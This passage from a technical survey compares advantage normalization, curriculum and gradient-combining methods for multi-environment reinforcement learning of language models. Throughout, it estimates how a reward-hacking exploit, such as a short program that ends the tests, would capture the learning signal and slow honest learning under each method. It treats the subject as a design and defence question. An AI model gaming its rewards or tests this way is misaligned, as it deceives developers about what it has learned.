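Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, also defend the division. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Prompts with low variance can therefore tolerate larger steps, and dividing by the standard deviation makes their steps larger. They then compared three divisors on mathematics problems, with three runs of each. The figures are final accuracies in per cent.

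| Divisor | 1.5B model, easier school problems | 1.5B model, harder school problems | 1.5B model, MATH level 2 | 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| The batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

Dividing by group did best in the smaller model, even though the researchers used the learning rate that worked best without division. In the larger model, the differences were within the normal variation between runs. That model could solve 68% of its training problems at the start, so few groups produced a gradient, and those that did had similar success rates. Ge and colleagues also point out that with groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5.

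Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a drawback when nearly all attempts in the group get the same reward. A single honest failure among 15 successful exploits gets an advantage of about −3.9, about four times the −0.94 it would get without the division.

### Division by the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes across the whole training batch instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the formula for the version that samples several rollouts per prompt:

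$$A'_i=r_i-\mu_{\text{group}},\qquad A_i=\frac{A'_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

According to *REINFORCE++*, a standard deviation calculated from a few rollouts biases the update. Over a batch of about 1,000 rollouts, the standard deviation is nearly constant, so the bias almost disappears.

Dividing by $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ doesn't balance a mixture, because all environments share the same divisor and so keep the same relative shares. It can also create a new way for an exploit to slow clean learning. In the ten-environment suite, nine clean environments have a success rate of 2% and the exploit in the tenth eventually works half the time. As the exploit spreads, $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ rises from 0.136 to 0.200, which shrinks every clean advantage to 68% of its former size. With Dr. GRPO or ordinary GRPO, the exploit doesn't change the clean environments' advantages.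 The Adam optimizer would offset part of the shrinkage, since it largely cancels a constant change in gradient scale, but Ge and colleagues note that it doesn't fully cancel a factor that varies during training.

### A running figure for each environment

In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to an approach like PopArt's. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on image and video tasks with different kinds of rewards. For example, a mathematics answer is right or wrong, while a box drawn around an object gets partial credit based on its overlap with the correct box. They argue that GRPO weights prompts within a task incorrectly, and that removing its division by the standard deviation of rewards lets some tasks dominate others.

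Their method, EMA-GRPO, keeps running averages of the reward and the squared reward for each task $\tau$, and divides by the resulting standard deviation:

$$m_1^\tau\leftarrow\beta m_1^\tau+(1-\beta)\overline{R},\qquad m_2^\tau\leftarrow\beta m_2^\tau+(1-\beta)\overline{R^2},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{m_2^\tau-(m_1^\tau)^2}}.$$

The bars over $R$ and $R^2$ denote averages over the task's rewards in the current batch, and $\beta$ is 0.99. The code also clips advantages to [−5, 5] because the running estimates are unreliable at first.

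Feng and colleagues compared EMA-GRPO with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and their model before reinforcement learning. "Grounding" in the table means locating something in an image, in a stretch of video, or in both space and time.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Grounding in time | 31.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
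| Grounding in space | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Grounding in space and time | 27.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking objects | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Marking out objects | 62.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO scored highest on every task, and its average across the six is 3.5 points above GRPO's and 3.2 above Dr. GRPO's. GRPO lowered the scores for spatial grounding and segmentation from their levels before reinforcement learning, while EMA-GRPO raised both, as one would expect if some tasks had been losing out to others. The tracking result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Feng and colleagues expected tasks with partial credit to suffer under Dr. GRPO, but tracking, which gives partial credit, did better with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. The comparison also gives only one result per method and doesn't report the variation between runs.

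A running figure has two weaknesses when an exploit appears, the first of which is delay. Suppose the exploit's success rate jumps from 2% to 50% in a single step. Its environment would at first have 59% of the suite's absolute advantage, the same share as without division. That share would fall to 44% after 10 steps and 33% after 50, and eventually approach 28%. An exploit that spreads within a few dozen steps could therefore do much of its damage before the divisor adjusts.

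The other weakness is that EMA-GRPO's divisor includes reward differences between prompts. If an exploit always works on half of an environment's prompts and the model solves the rest honestly 2% of the time, the divisor rises from 0.14 to 0.50. The exploited prompts form silent groups and provide no learning signal, but advantages on the other prompts shrink to 28% of what they would be with the exploit closed. The normalization would therefore slow honest learning in that environment.

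Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, use a divisor that avoids this problem. They calculate each group's standard deviation $\sigma_u$ and combine these figures over the set $U$ of the task's prompts in the batch:

$$\sigma_{\text{task}}=\sqrt{\frac1{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\sigma_u^2}.$$

Silent groups lower this figure, so in the same example the advantages on the remaining prompts would grow by a factor of about 1.4.

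Lv and colleagues measured how much the size of advantages varies across nine kinds of long-document task under different methods. They calculated the mean absolute advantage for each task, then divided the standard deviation across tasks by the average. The result was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 for their own divisor, where 0 would mean that every task had the same mean absolute advantage.

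Evening out the advantages did not clearly produce a better model. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0 on six benchmarks with Lv and colleagues' full method, compared with 62.2 with GRPO. Its score was 4.5 points higher on a benchmark that requires combining many documents, but 2 points lower on one that tests retrieval. The method also changes the weights of easy and hard prompts, so the new divisor may not be responsible for the gain. Two of the four reweighting settings they tried gave averages of 61.3 and 61.5, below plain GRPO.

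### Normalizing each environment's current batch

For each task, *AgentRL* (2025) takes the advantages of all the task's tokens in the current batch only, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Without this step, performance dropped clearly and the model learned different tasks at different rates. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) applies the same step after GRPO's own normalization. Doing so would leave the exploitable environment with about 29% of the suite's total absolute advantage.

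Averaging over tokens distorts the advantages when successes and failures differ in length. Suppose half of an environment's rollouts are exploits of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1, and half are failed honest attempts of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −1. The mean over tokens is −0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.57, so after normalization each exploit token gets +3.2 and each failure token only −0.32. In a group where every attempt failed, each token would get +1.4 instead of zero, so the update would reinforce those failures. Giving every rollout equal weight in the average would avoid both effects.

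*Dr. MAS* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison, but of agents in a team instead of environments. On a search task, average accuracy rose from 28.0% with shared statistics to 43.8% when each agent had its own mean and standard deviation. A separate standard deviation alone gave 42.9%, and a separate mean alone gave 39.1%. However, the agents in this test did not share a language model, so the gain can't come from reducing competition for the same weights.

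*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes AgentRL's approach for equalizing scale without accounting for how far learning has progressed on each task. The same objection applies to exploits, since normalization scales an environment's advantages the same way whether its rewards come from new skills or from cheating.

### Full equalization

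A developer could go further and give every environment the same mean absolute advantage. If $m_k$ is the current mean for environment $k$ and $M$ is the target, the code multiplies all of that environment's advantages by $M/m_k$. Each environment in the suite would then always account for 10% of the total absolute advantage.

Dividing advantages by a standard deviation equalizes their root mean square across environments, but not their mean absolute value. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is $p$, the mean absolute advantage is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the root mean square to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After the division, an environment's mean absolute advantage is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 3.6 times as large at a success rate of 50% as at 2%.

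The two quantities correspond to different parts of the gradient. If the gradients of the log-probabilities are similar in size, the average update grows with $p(1-p)$, while the random noise around it grows with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Full equalization makes the average updates similar in size, so the noise becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An environment with a success rate of 0.1% would then add about 16 times as much noise as one with a success rate of 50%.

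In an extreme case, one rollout can dominate. Suppose each environment has 13 prompts in a batch of 2,080 rollouts, and one environment's success rate is 0.1%. In about four batches out of five, it has no successes, so $m_k$ is zero and there is nothing to scale. When one rollout does succeed, it gets half of the environment's 10% share, as much as 104 average rollouts. If that success is a newly discovered exploit, equalization strongly reinforces it. Nearly solved environments have the same problem with rare failures. At a success rate of 99%, a single failure in a group of 16 gets an advantage about 50 times the environment's average absolute advantage.

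A lower limit on $m_k$ would reduce these extremes, but environments with $m_k$ below the limit would get less than an equal share. PopArt similarly sets a lower limit of 0.0001 on its standard deviation.

### The exploitable environment's share under each method

The table shows the effect of each divisor on the ten-environment suite. The earlier assumptions still apply, including groups of 16 and the same success rate for every prompt in an environment. The calculations also assume that the code keeps silent groups and that the running figure has had time to settle. The last column uses the same cap and perpendicular gradients as the earlier clipping example.

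| Divisor | Share when the exploit works 50% of the time | Share when it works 99% of the time | Size of clean environments' steps after gradient clipping, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 59% | 5.3% | 24% |
| Whole batch (*REINFORCE++*) | 59% | 5.3% | 24% |
| Each group (GRPO) | 43% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Running figure per environment (EMA-GRPO) | 28% | 7.3% | 68% |
| Full equalization | 10% | 10% | 100% |

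The shares for Dr. GRPO and GRPO come from the earlier table. Using a per-environment standard deviation replaces each $p(1-p)$ in the Dr. GRPO calculation with its square root, which gives $0.5/(0.5+9\times0.14)$, or 28%. If the developer kept EMA-GRPO's limit of ±5, this share would rise to about 31%, because the limit would reduce the advantage of a rare success in a clean environment from 6.7 to 5.

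Once the exploit works nearly every time, the methods that most restrained the exploitable environment while the exploit was spreading leave it with the largest share. By then, most of the remaining signal may push against the few honest attempts that fail. A developer could avoid this by scaling down environments above a chosen share without scaling up those below it.

These are shares of the advantage, and shares of the gradient can differ. With the 5.7-fold difference used earlier, a 10% share of the advantage could correspond to as little as 2% or as much as 39% of the summed gradient lengths.

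### When an exploit can inflate a score

Scaling makes the largest difference when one environment has a wide range of rewards. Suppose the tenth environment gives a score from 0 to 100 while the others still give 0 or 1. Honest attempts score about 40, the exploit scores 100, and each makes up half of the rollouts.

This environment has about 99% of the suite's absolute advantage, both without division and with batch division. GRPO lowers that share to 43%, a running figure to 28% and equalization to 10%. These shares are the same as in the 0/1 case because all three methods remove the scale of the scores. Similarly, in the Atari experiment without clipped rewards, the agent learned almost nothing without per-game scaling and passed the human median with it.

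Most of this imbalance would exist even without the exploit. If honest scores had a standard deviation of 10, the environment would already have 96% of the absolute advantage under Dr. GRPO. Dividing all its scores by 100 is an easy first step, and lowers its post-exploit share from 99% to 46%. But this only works for scores with a known maximum, which a measured speedup, for example, may not have.

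When advantages are divided by the whole batch's standard deviation, the inflated scores also directly shrink the clean environments' advantages. As the exploit spreads, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to 9, so each success in a clean environment gets only a third of its former advantage.

Dividing an environment's advantages by a running figure protects the other environments, but it doesn't protect honest learning within the exploitable one. The divisor rises from about 10 to 30, so a ten-point improvement in an honest solution counts a third as much as before. GRPO has a similar problem in any group that contains both exploits and honest attempts, because the gap between them outweighs the differences among the honest attempts.

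### Exploits and honest attempts in the same group

Rescaling can cap the share of one environment, but it can't make the update prefer an honest rollout to an exploit in the same group. Dividing every advantage in the group by the same positive number leaves their signs and ratios unchanged:

$$\frac{A_{\text{exploit}}}{A_{\text{honest}}}=\frac{r_{\text{exploit}}-\bar r}{r_{\text{honest}}-\bar r}.$$

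If an exploit and a real solution both earn 1, they get the same advantage regardless of the divisor. If the exploit earns 100 and an honest attempt earns 40, a group split evenly between them has a mean reward of 70, so the update discourages the honest attempt under every method in the table.

Scaling down an exploitable environment also slows honest learning there. Compared with no division, full equalization cuts the tenth environment's weight relative to a clean one by a factor of about 13, for honest solutions and exploits alike. The exploit may take longer to spread, but in Geodesic's toy model it would still take over eventually, because smaller steps don't change which behaviour earns more reward.

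Scaling also cannot create a signal where every attempt fails. In the suite, 72% of the clean groups give no signal, so equalization can only give more weight to the other 28%.

The measured benefits of per-environment scaling all come from ordinary multi-task training, where nobody planted and tracked an exploit. These results make it plausible that scaling would protect clean tasks from an exploit with much larger rewards. For 0/1 rewards, the case for scaling rests on arithmetic and is weaker, because the exploit's extra share is temporary and slows the clean tasks only through effects such as gradient clipping.

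## Choosing how often each environment is sampled and how much it counts

Scaling advantages changes how much each rollout counts. A developer can also change how many rollouts each environment supplies. Some mixing rules fix each environment's share of rollouts, while others adjust it during training based on a signal such as recent reward or advantage size. An exploit makes most of these signals misleading, and the effect on the clean environments depends on whether the rule then gives the exploitable environment more rollouts or fewer.

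### Fixed shares and caps

In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), every batch has a fixed ratio of samples from each domain, and only the difficulty within each domain changes, from problems the model usually passes to ones it usually fails. *RISED* (2026) also fixes each environment's proportion and chooses only among the prompts inside it. An exploit can't change these proportions, so the clean environments get as many prompts as they would if the exploit didn't exist.

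This guarantee covers only the quantity the developer fixes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 training environments, and the 22 that cover science and education contain about 85% of the tasks. Sampling every task with equal probability would give those 22 about 85% of the training, while sampling every environment with equal probability and then choosing a task within it would give them 15%. *Avalon-M1* also samples the environment first, but not with equal probability. If a developer sampled by task instead, one exploitable environment with a huge supply of generated tasks could fill most of the mixture.

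How quickly rollouts finish can also change the mix. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adjusts its sampling so that completed rollouts, not just the prompts sent out, match the configured shares. This could matter for exploits, because a three-line program that ends the tests takes less time to generate than a long honest solution. Training on whichever rollouts finish first would then overrepresent exploits. The paper shows that completed rollouts follow their targets, but it doesn't test whether this improves accuracy.

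Even when an environment's share of the prompts is fixed, its share of the learning signal can be much larger. In the ten-environment suite, the exploitable environment supplies 10% of the prompts but can account for 43% of the absolute advantage under GRPO.

Adaptive rules can include limits too. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) mixes its adaptive choices with uniform sampling, which gives every task a minimum share. If half of the sampling is uniform, each of ten environments gets at least 5%, and none gets more than 55%. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) reserves 20% of the simulation budget in every update for the environment the agent is ultimately meant to master.

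A direct cap on each environment's share of the prompts can be tighter. With a cap of 20%, one exploitable environment can reduce the other nine's share from 90% to 80%, a loss of about a ninth. Three environments with the same flaw could still take 60% between them, so a single cap on the combined share of all environments that use the same scoring code would be safer. However, a cap also limits honest environments where the model is learning quickly.

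### Filtering out silent groups

*DAPO* (2025) reports that training reaches the same performance faster when silent groups are replaced with new prompts. But this filter sets no target for each environment's share of the batch. In the suite, when the exploit works half the time, the filter raises the exploitable environment's share from 10% to about 29%. When the exploit works 99% of the time, only 14.9% of that environment's groups survive, compared with 27.6% of groups from the clean environments, and its share falls to $0.149/(0.149+9\times0.276)$, or about 6%.

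The clean environments lose less than you might expect from the 29%. The exploit's groups help fill the batch, so the code generates rollouts for about 2.9 prompts for each one it keeps, compared with 3.6 before. Each update contains a fifth fewer clean groups but also needs a fifth less generation, so the clean environments contribute as much per rollout as before. They fall behind only if the developer compares runs after the same number of updates, or if the updates take most of the computing time.

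Bay and Yearick find that the fraction of prompts DAPO discards rises as the model masters more of them, but levels off below one because the model still succeeds on some attempts and fails on others for some prompts. An exploit that settles at an 85% success rate would keep its prompts in this mixed state. If the other attempts failed, that environment would make up about 27% of the batch for the rest of training.

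*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the related criticism that the filter discards most hard prompts along with the easy ones, which biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at hard prompts instead. This should help in clean environments where the model succeeds 2% of the time, but it also gives the model more chances to find a rare exploit. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, though they could delay it by reordering the prompts.

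### Curricula that follow the learning signal

Many adaptive curricula treat the choice of environment as a multi-armed bandit. In this standard problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use the mean absolute advantage as the payout. Their method, SEC, keeps a score $Q_c$ for each category of problem and samples category $c$ with probability $P(c)$:

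$$Q_c\leftarrow\alpha\,a_c+(1-\alpha)\,Q_c,\qquad P(c)=\frac{e^{Q_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the category's mean absolute advantage in the latest batch, $\alpha$ controls how quickly the score changes, and $\tau$ is a temperature. For 0/1 rewards and large groups, $a_c=2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so SEC tends to sample categories that the model solves about half the time.

SEC worked well on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on nine categories (three kinds of puzzle, each at three levels of difficulty) and tested it on harder puzzles than it had trained on. Compared with random sampling, SEC raised accuracy from 25.4% to 31.2% on Zebra logic puzzles and from 25.1% to 32.7% on ARC, where the model has to infer a rule from examples. Accuracy on the hardest Countdown puzzles collapsed partway through training with random sampling but stayed stable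 with SEC.

An exploit would make the same rule harmful. In the suite, the exploitable environment has a mean absolute advantage of 0.967 when the exploit works half the time, compared with 0.141 for each clean environment. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 for the nine categories. At that temperature, the exploitable environment would get

$$\frac{e^{0.967/0.2}}{e^{0.967/0.2}+9\,e^{0.141/0.2}}\approx87\%$$

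of the prompts. The nine clean environments together would drop from 90% to 13%, and would therefore learn at about a seventh of their usual speed. Here the clean environments lose rollouts directly, so the harm doesn't depend on gradient clipping.

| Mixing rule | Exploitable environment's share of the batch, exploit at 50% | Its share of absolute advantage, exploit at 50% | Its share of the batch, exploit at 99% |
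|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of prompts | 10% | 43% | 10% |
| DAPO's filter | 29% | 43% | 6% |
| SEC, temperature 1 | 20% | 64% | 9% |
| SEC, temperature 0.2 | 87% | 98% | 7% |

These figures assume that SEC's scores have settled. With $\alpha=0.5$, as in the nine-category run, that takes only a few steps, so the extra share would disappear soon after the model mastered the exploit. If the exploit instead levelled off at 85% of attempts and the rest failed, the environment would keep about 59% of the prompts at the lower temperature.

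*DUMP* (2025) also uses absolute advantage to choose among datasets, but gives a bonus to those it has sampled less. Sampling by gradient length would have a similar weakness whenever an exploit produced long gradients.

Absolute advantage can also be a poor guide when there are no exploits, because it may stay large on a task where the model has stopped improving. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, therefore combine it with a measure of progress:

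$$u_k=(1+s_k)\,a_k.$$

Here $a_k$ is environment $k$'s mean absolute advantage over the last 16 steps. To get $s_k$, the code fits a straight line to the environment's reward over those steps and divides the line's slope by the sum of all the environments' absolute slopes. The sampler picks environments with a high $u_k$ more often but still samples the others.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. Compared with random sampling, SEC raised accuracy on the logic puzzles from 64.0% to 85.1% but lowered it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 72.7% to 53.5%. PAC scored 88.8% on logic and 73.4% on MATH500. This looks like the fast-learning logic task crowding out mathematics under SEC, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The paper gives the same scores for SEC as for PAC without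 its progress term, although the two methods use different samplers. And with a 32-billion-parameter model, SEC raised the MATH500 score from 64.8% to 82.0%.

PAC gave the logic puzzles about 60% of the samples between steps 50 and 200, then about a quarter once the model had nearly mastered them. An exploit that the model learns quickly would also produce large advantages and a steep rise in reward, so PAC would treat it the same way. The progress multiplier could nearly double its $u_k$. When the reward levelled off, the multiplier would return to 1 and $u_k$ would depend only on the absolute advantage. An exploit stuck at 85% would then have a $u_k$ of about 0.65, still far above the 0.14 of a clean environment.

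A longer window would make PAC react less to a short burst of exploitation. But it would also remove the benefit on honest tasks, since windows of 128 steps or more did worse than random sampling in one of the paper's tests.

*Avalon-M1* samples environments according to their absolute learning progress, and less often as performance saturates. This rule too would favour an exploitable environment while the model was learning the exploit. If "absolute" means that a fall in reward counts as much as a rise, the rule would also send more rollouts to a clean environment whose reward was falling, which would offset part of the harm.

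*Transferability for General Reasoning* uses a curriculum that favours domains whose gradients align with those of the others, as well as domains with a large learning signal. According to the paper, a curriculum based only on the size of the learning signal over-commits to narrow domains. An exploit that is useful in only one environment should score low on alignment. But if several environments shared a loophole, their gradients would align, and each would raise the others' scores.

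### A test with false rewards

No published study appears to have run these curricula on a mixture with planted exploits. The closest is *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and replaced the rewards for half of them with coin flips. These problems are rewarded half the time whatever the model writes, so a curriculum treats them as ideally difficult.

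| How the code selected problems | Corrupted problems among those selected, at the start | The same at step 100 | Average accuracy on held-out competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 82% | 87% | 15.2% |
| Gradient similar to other training problems | 34% | 48% | 39.1% |
| Gradient similar to a trusted validation set (GradAlign) | 18% | 30% | 44.4% |

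Selecting problems of medium difficulty worked far worse than not selecting at all. GradAlign did best because it also uses a small set of problems with reliable rewards. It computes the gradient that would improve the model on that set, then picks the training problems whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to it.

Coin flips are an imperfect stand-in for exploits. They give a reward half the time indefinitely, whereas an exploit's success rate may stay near half for only a few dozen steps, so the experiment probably exaggerates how long the false signal lasts. But an exploit consistently reinforces one behaviour and random rewards don't, so each misdirected rollout could do more harm with a real exploit.

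GradAlign would protect against exploits only if they didn't work on the validation problems. If an exploit did work there, its gradient would align well with the validation gradient, and GradAlign would select more exploitable problems. The validation problems also have to test the skills the developer wants, but the set can be small. In a separate test on Countdown, accuracy was 32.7% with ten validation problems and 34.0% with 100, compared with 10.4% for random selection. GradAlign adds about 65% to the computation.

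### Giving more weight to the worst task

Ramesh and colleagues adjust the mixture in the opposite direction, toward tasks with low reward. Their method, MT-GRPO, starts from the goal of maximizing average reward while keeping the gap between any two of the $K$ tasks below a limit $\varepsilon$. They replace this with an objective that is easier to optimize:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_z\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_kJ_k(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|z_k-\frac1K\right|.$$

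Here $J_k$ is the average reward on task $k$, and the task weights $z_k$ are positive and add up to 1. For a given model, the inner step finds the weights that minimize the total. With $\varepsilon=0$, it puts all the weight on the task with the lowest reward. The second term penalizes unequal weights, so the objective approaches the ordinary average when $\varepsilon$ is large.

The code stores each weight as a logit $\xi_k$, converts the logits to weights with a softmax, and updates them after every step:

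$$\xi_k\leftarrow\xi_k-\beta\,z_k\Big(s_k-\sum_j z_js_j\Big).$$

In the strict worst-task version, $s_k$ is $J_k$. Tasks whose reward is below the weighted average then gain weight, and tasks above it lose weight.

Similar methods outside reinforcement learning use the training loss to judge how well the model is doing on each task. This doesn't work with GRPO, because the loss can be zero whether every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. In fact, the advantages in any group add up to zero, so the objective without a drift penalty is zero for every group before the weights change. Ramesh and colleagues therefore use the reward instead.

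They first tried the strict version on Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles. The weights quickly collapsed onto whichever task was currently worst, and Countdown got almost no weight for most of the run. A penalty on large logits prevented the collapse, but mainly by pushing the weights back toward equality. The final method instead uses

$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k,\qquad I_k=J_{\text{GRPO},k}(\theta_{t+1})-J_{\text{GRPO},k}(\theta_t).$$

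The improvement term $I_k$ is the change in a task's GRPO objective over one update. This change measures how far the update shifted probability toward the task's better rollouts, even though the objective's starting value doesn't measure success. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to the dot product of the task's gradient and the combined update. A task therefore gains weight if its reward is low or if recent updates have hardly improved it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two factors.

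Silent groups can still distort the mixture. When the researchers used the adaptive weights without any further correction, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but filled only about 45% of the batch after filtering. MT-GRPO therefore also includes a ratio-preserving sampler:

1. It draws a target number of groups for each task according to the weights.
2. It generates about three times as many groups as it needs, and more for tasks that have recently produced many silent groups. If 72% of a task's groups are silent, it multiplies that task's sampling weight by 3.6. The multiplier can't exceed 5.
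3. It discards the silent groups and counts what remains for each task.
4. If a task is short of its target, it generates more groups for that task, for up to ten further rounds in the three-task experiment and two in the nine-task one.

In the three-task experiment, accuracy on the worst task was 30.3% with GRPO, 52.6% with DAPO and 58.8% with MT-GRPO. DAPO alone achieved most of MT-GRPO's 28-point gain over GRPO. The sampler with equal weights reached 54.6% on the worst task and raised average accuracy from DAPO's 65.2% to 68.9%. Adaptive weights without the sampler raised GRPO's worst-task accuracy to 41.9% but lowered its average from 52.0% to 43.9%.

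On nine tasks, the same three puzzles at three difficulties each, MT-GRPO reached 46.3% on the worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Higher values of $\lambda$ improved the worst task but lowered the average. The gain over DAPO was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, from 25.0% to 37.6%.

MT-GRPO took about 10% longer per step than DAPO in the three-task experiment, but it reached 50% on the worst task after 39 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO.

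### What an exploit would do to worst-task weights

Ramesh and colleagues didn't test MT-GRPO with planted exploits. They describe the reweighting as reliable when rewards are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the answer. But unit tests meet this definition and can still have loopholes.

The method should protect the clean environments well. In the suite, when the exploit works half the time, limiting the exploitable environment to 10% of the groups that carry a signal would lower that environment's share of absolute advantage from 43% to 17%. Each clean environment would have as many groups that carry a signal in every update as it has in the control run.

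The adaptive weights would then lower the exploitable environment's share further. Its reward is high and rising, so both parts of $s_k$ lower its weight, whereas SEC and PAC would raise it. In the three-task experiment, the optimizer could move each logit by roughly 0.025 per step. At that speed, the environment's weight would fall from 10% to about 3% in 25 steps, which is fast enough to affect an exploit that takes a few dozen steps to spread.

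The reduction would also help after the model mastered the exploit. At a 99% success rate, a sampler with fixed equal weights would have to generate almost seven groups for each one it kept, and many of the kept groups could discourage honest attempts.

However, the exploitable environment's own task would suffer. Suppose the model earns reward on 99% of attempts but solves only 2% of the problems honestly. MT-GRPO would rank this environment as the best in the suite and give it very few rollouts. The developer would see the lowest reward among the environments rise, even though the model's weakest skill had not improved. If the developer later closed the exploit, the model would do badly on the task because it had never learned it.

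A broken environment, in which no attempt can succeed, creates the opposite problem. Its reward is always zero and never improves, so both parts of $s_k$ would keep raising its weight. The sampler would then use its extra rounds on groups that are always silent. If the tests reject correct programs but have a loophole, the extra rollouts would also make the model more likely to find the loophole.

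*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, gives extra samples to application domains with success rates well below average. It considers only domains with enough valid attempts and few environment errors, so that it doesn't mistake a technical failure for a lack of skill. A similar condition would make worst-task weights safer, though it wouldn't catch an incorrect test that runs without an error.

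### Using a score that the exploit can't fool

A developer could replace the training reward in these rules with a trusted score on held-out problems. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) does something similar, using a bandit that chooses among difficulty levels and is rewarded for recent gains in validation accuracy. If the validation scorer is sound, learning an exploit would earn the bandit no reward, so the curriculum would move to other material.

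The same replacement could backfire in a worst-task rule. The trusted score would show that the model hadn't learned the exploitable environment's task, and the rule would sample that environment more often. But the update would still use the faulty reward, so the extra rollouts would mostly reinforce the exploit. They would help only after the developer had repaired the scorer.

It would be safer to use the trusted score to decide whether an environment should get its share. For example, the code could multiply SEC's signal by the fraction of rewarded rollouts that pass the trusted check. If half of all rollouts earn reward but only 2% of all rollouts are honest successes, that fraction is 4%. The exploitable environment's signal would drop from 0.967 to 0.039. At a temperature of 0.2, its share of the prompts would drop from 87% to about 6%. A worst-task rule could hold such an environment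 at a small fixed share until someone inspects it.

This check needs little data when an exploit is common. If only 4% of rewarded rollouts are honest, inspecting ten rewarded rollouts will almost always reveal the problem. Measuring slow progress takes much more data. With 400 rollouts in each measurement, a rise in honest success from 2% to 3% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 1.1 percentage points. A curriculum based on honest progress on hard tasks would therefore need larger samples or have to average over many steps, which would delay its response.

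## Handling conflicting gradients and training environments separately

Mixing rules control how much each environment contributes to an update, but not the direction each one pushes the shared weights, so two environments with equal shares can still undo each other's progress. Developers can alter the gradients before adding them up, or train on the environments separately so that no update combines their gradients.

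### Projecting out a conflict

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of environment $j$'s average reward. A small weight update $\eta d$ changes that reward by about $\eta\langle g_j,d\rangle$. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other environment's reward.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients":

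1. Compute a separate gradient for each environment in the batch.
2. Take one environment's gradient $g_i$ and compare it with the original gradients of the others, in random order.
3. Whenever the inner product with another gradient $g_j$ is negative, subtract the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j.$$

4. Repeat this for every environment, then add up the results.

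In a model with two weights, a clean environment might produce an honest gradient of (1, 0) and another environment an exploit gradient of (−3, 4). Their inner product is −3. The plain sum is (−2, 4), whose inner product with the honest gradient is −2, so to first order the update makes the model worse at the honest task.

PCGrad turns the honest gradient into $(1,0)+\frac{3}{25}(-3,4)=(0.64,\,0.48)$ and the exploit gradient into $(-3,4)+3\,(1,0)=(0,4)$. Their sum is (0.64, 4.48). The honest task now gains 0.64, compared with 1 from its own gradient alone.

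The exploit gradient still determines most of the update's direction. When two gradients conflict, the projection shortens both by the same factor (0.8 here), so the exploit gradient remains five times as long as the honest one. But the exploit gradient's length no longer affects the honest task's gain, which is always $1-\cos^2$ times what the honest gradient would achieve alone. This guarantee doesn't extend to three or more environments, because removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another.

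Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to do damage when one is also much longer than the other and the objective curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than predicted and hurts the other more. They don't consider conflict alone harmful, since the plain sum of the gradients is still the right direction for raising total reward. On multi-task reinforcement learning problems, they report an absolute improvement of more than 30% from their method.

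### Other ways to combine gradients

*GradNorm* (2018) adjusts each task's weight until the weighted gradients have similar lengths, with somewhat longer gradients for tasks that are learning slowly. In its original tests, it matched or beat an exhaustive search over fixed weights. It measures learning speed by comparing a task's current loss with its starting loss. This would not work with GRPO, because GRPO's objective can be zero at any level of skill.

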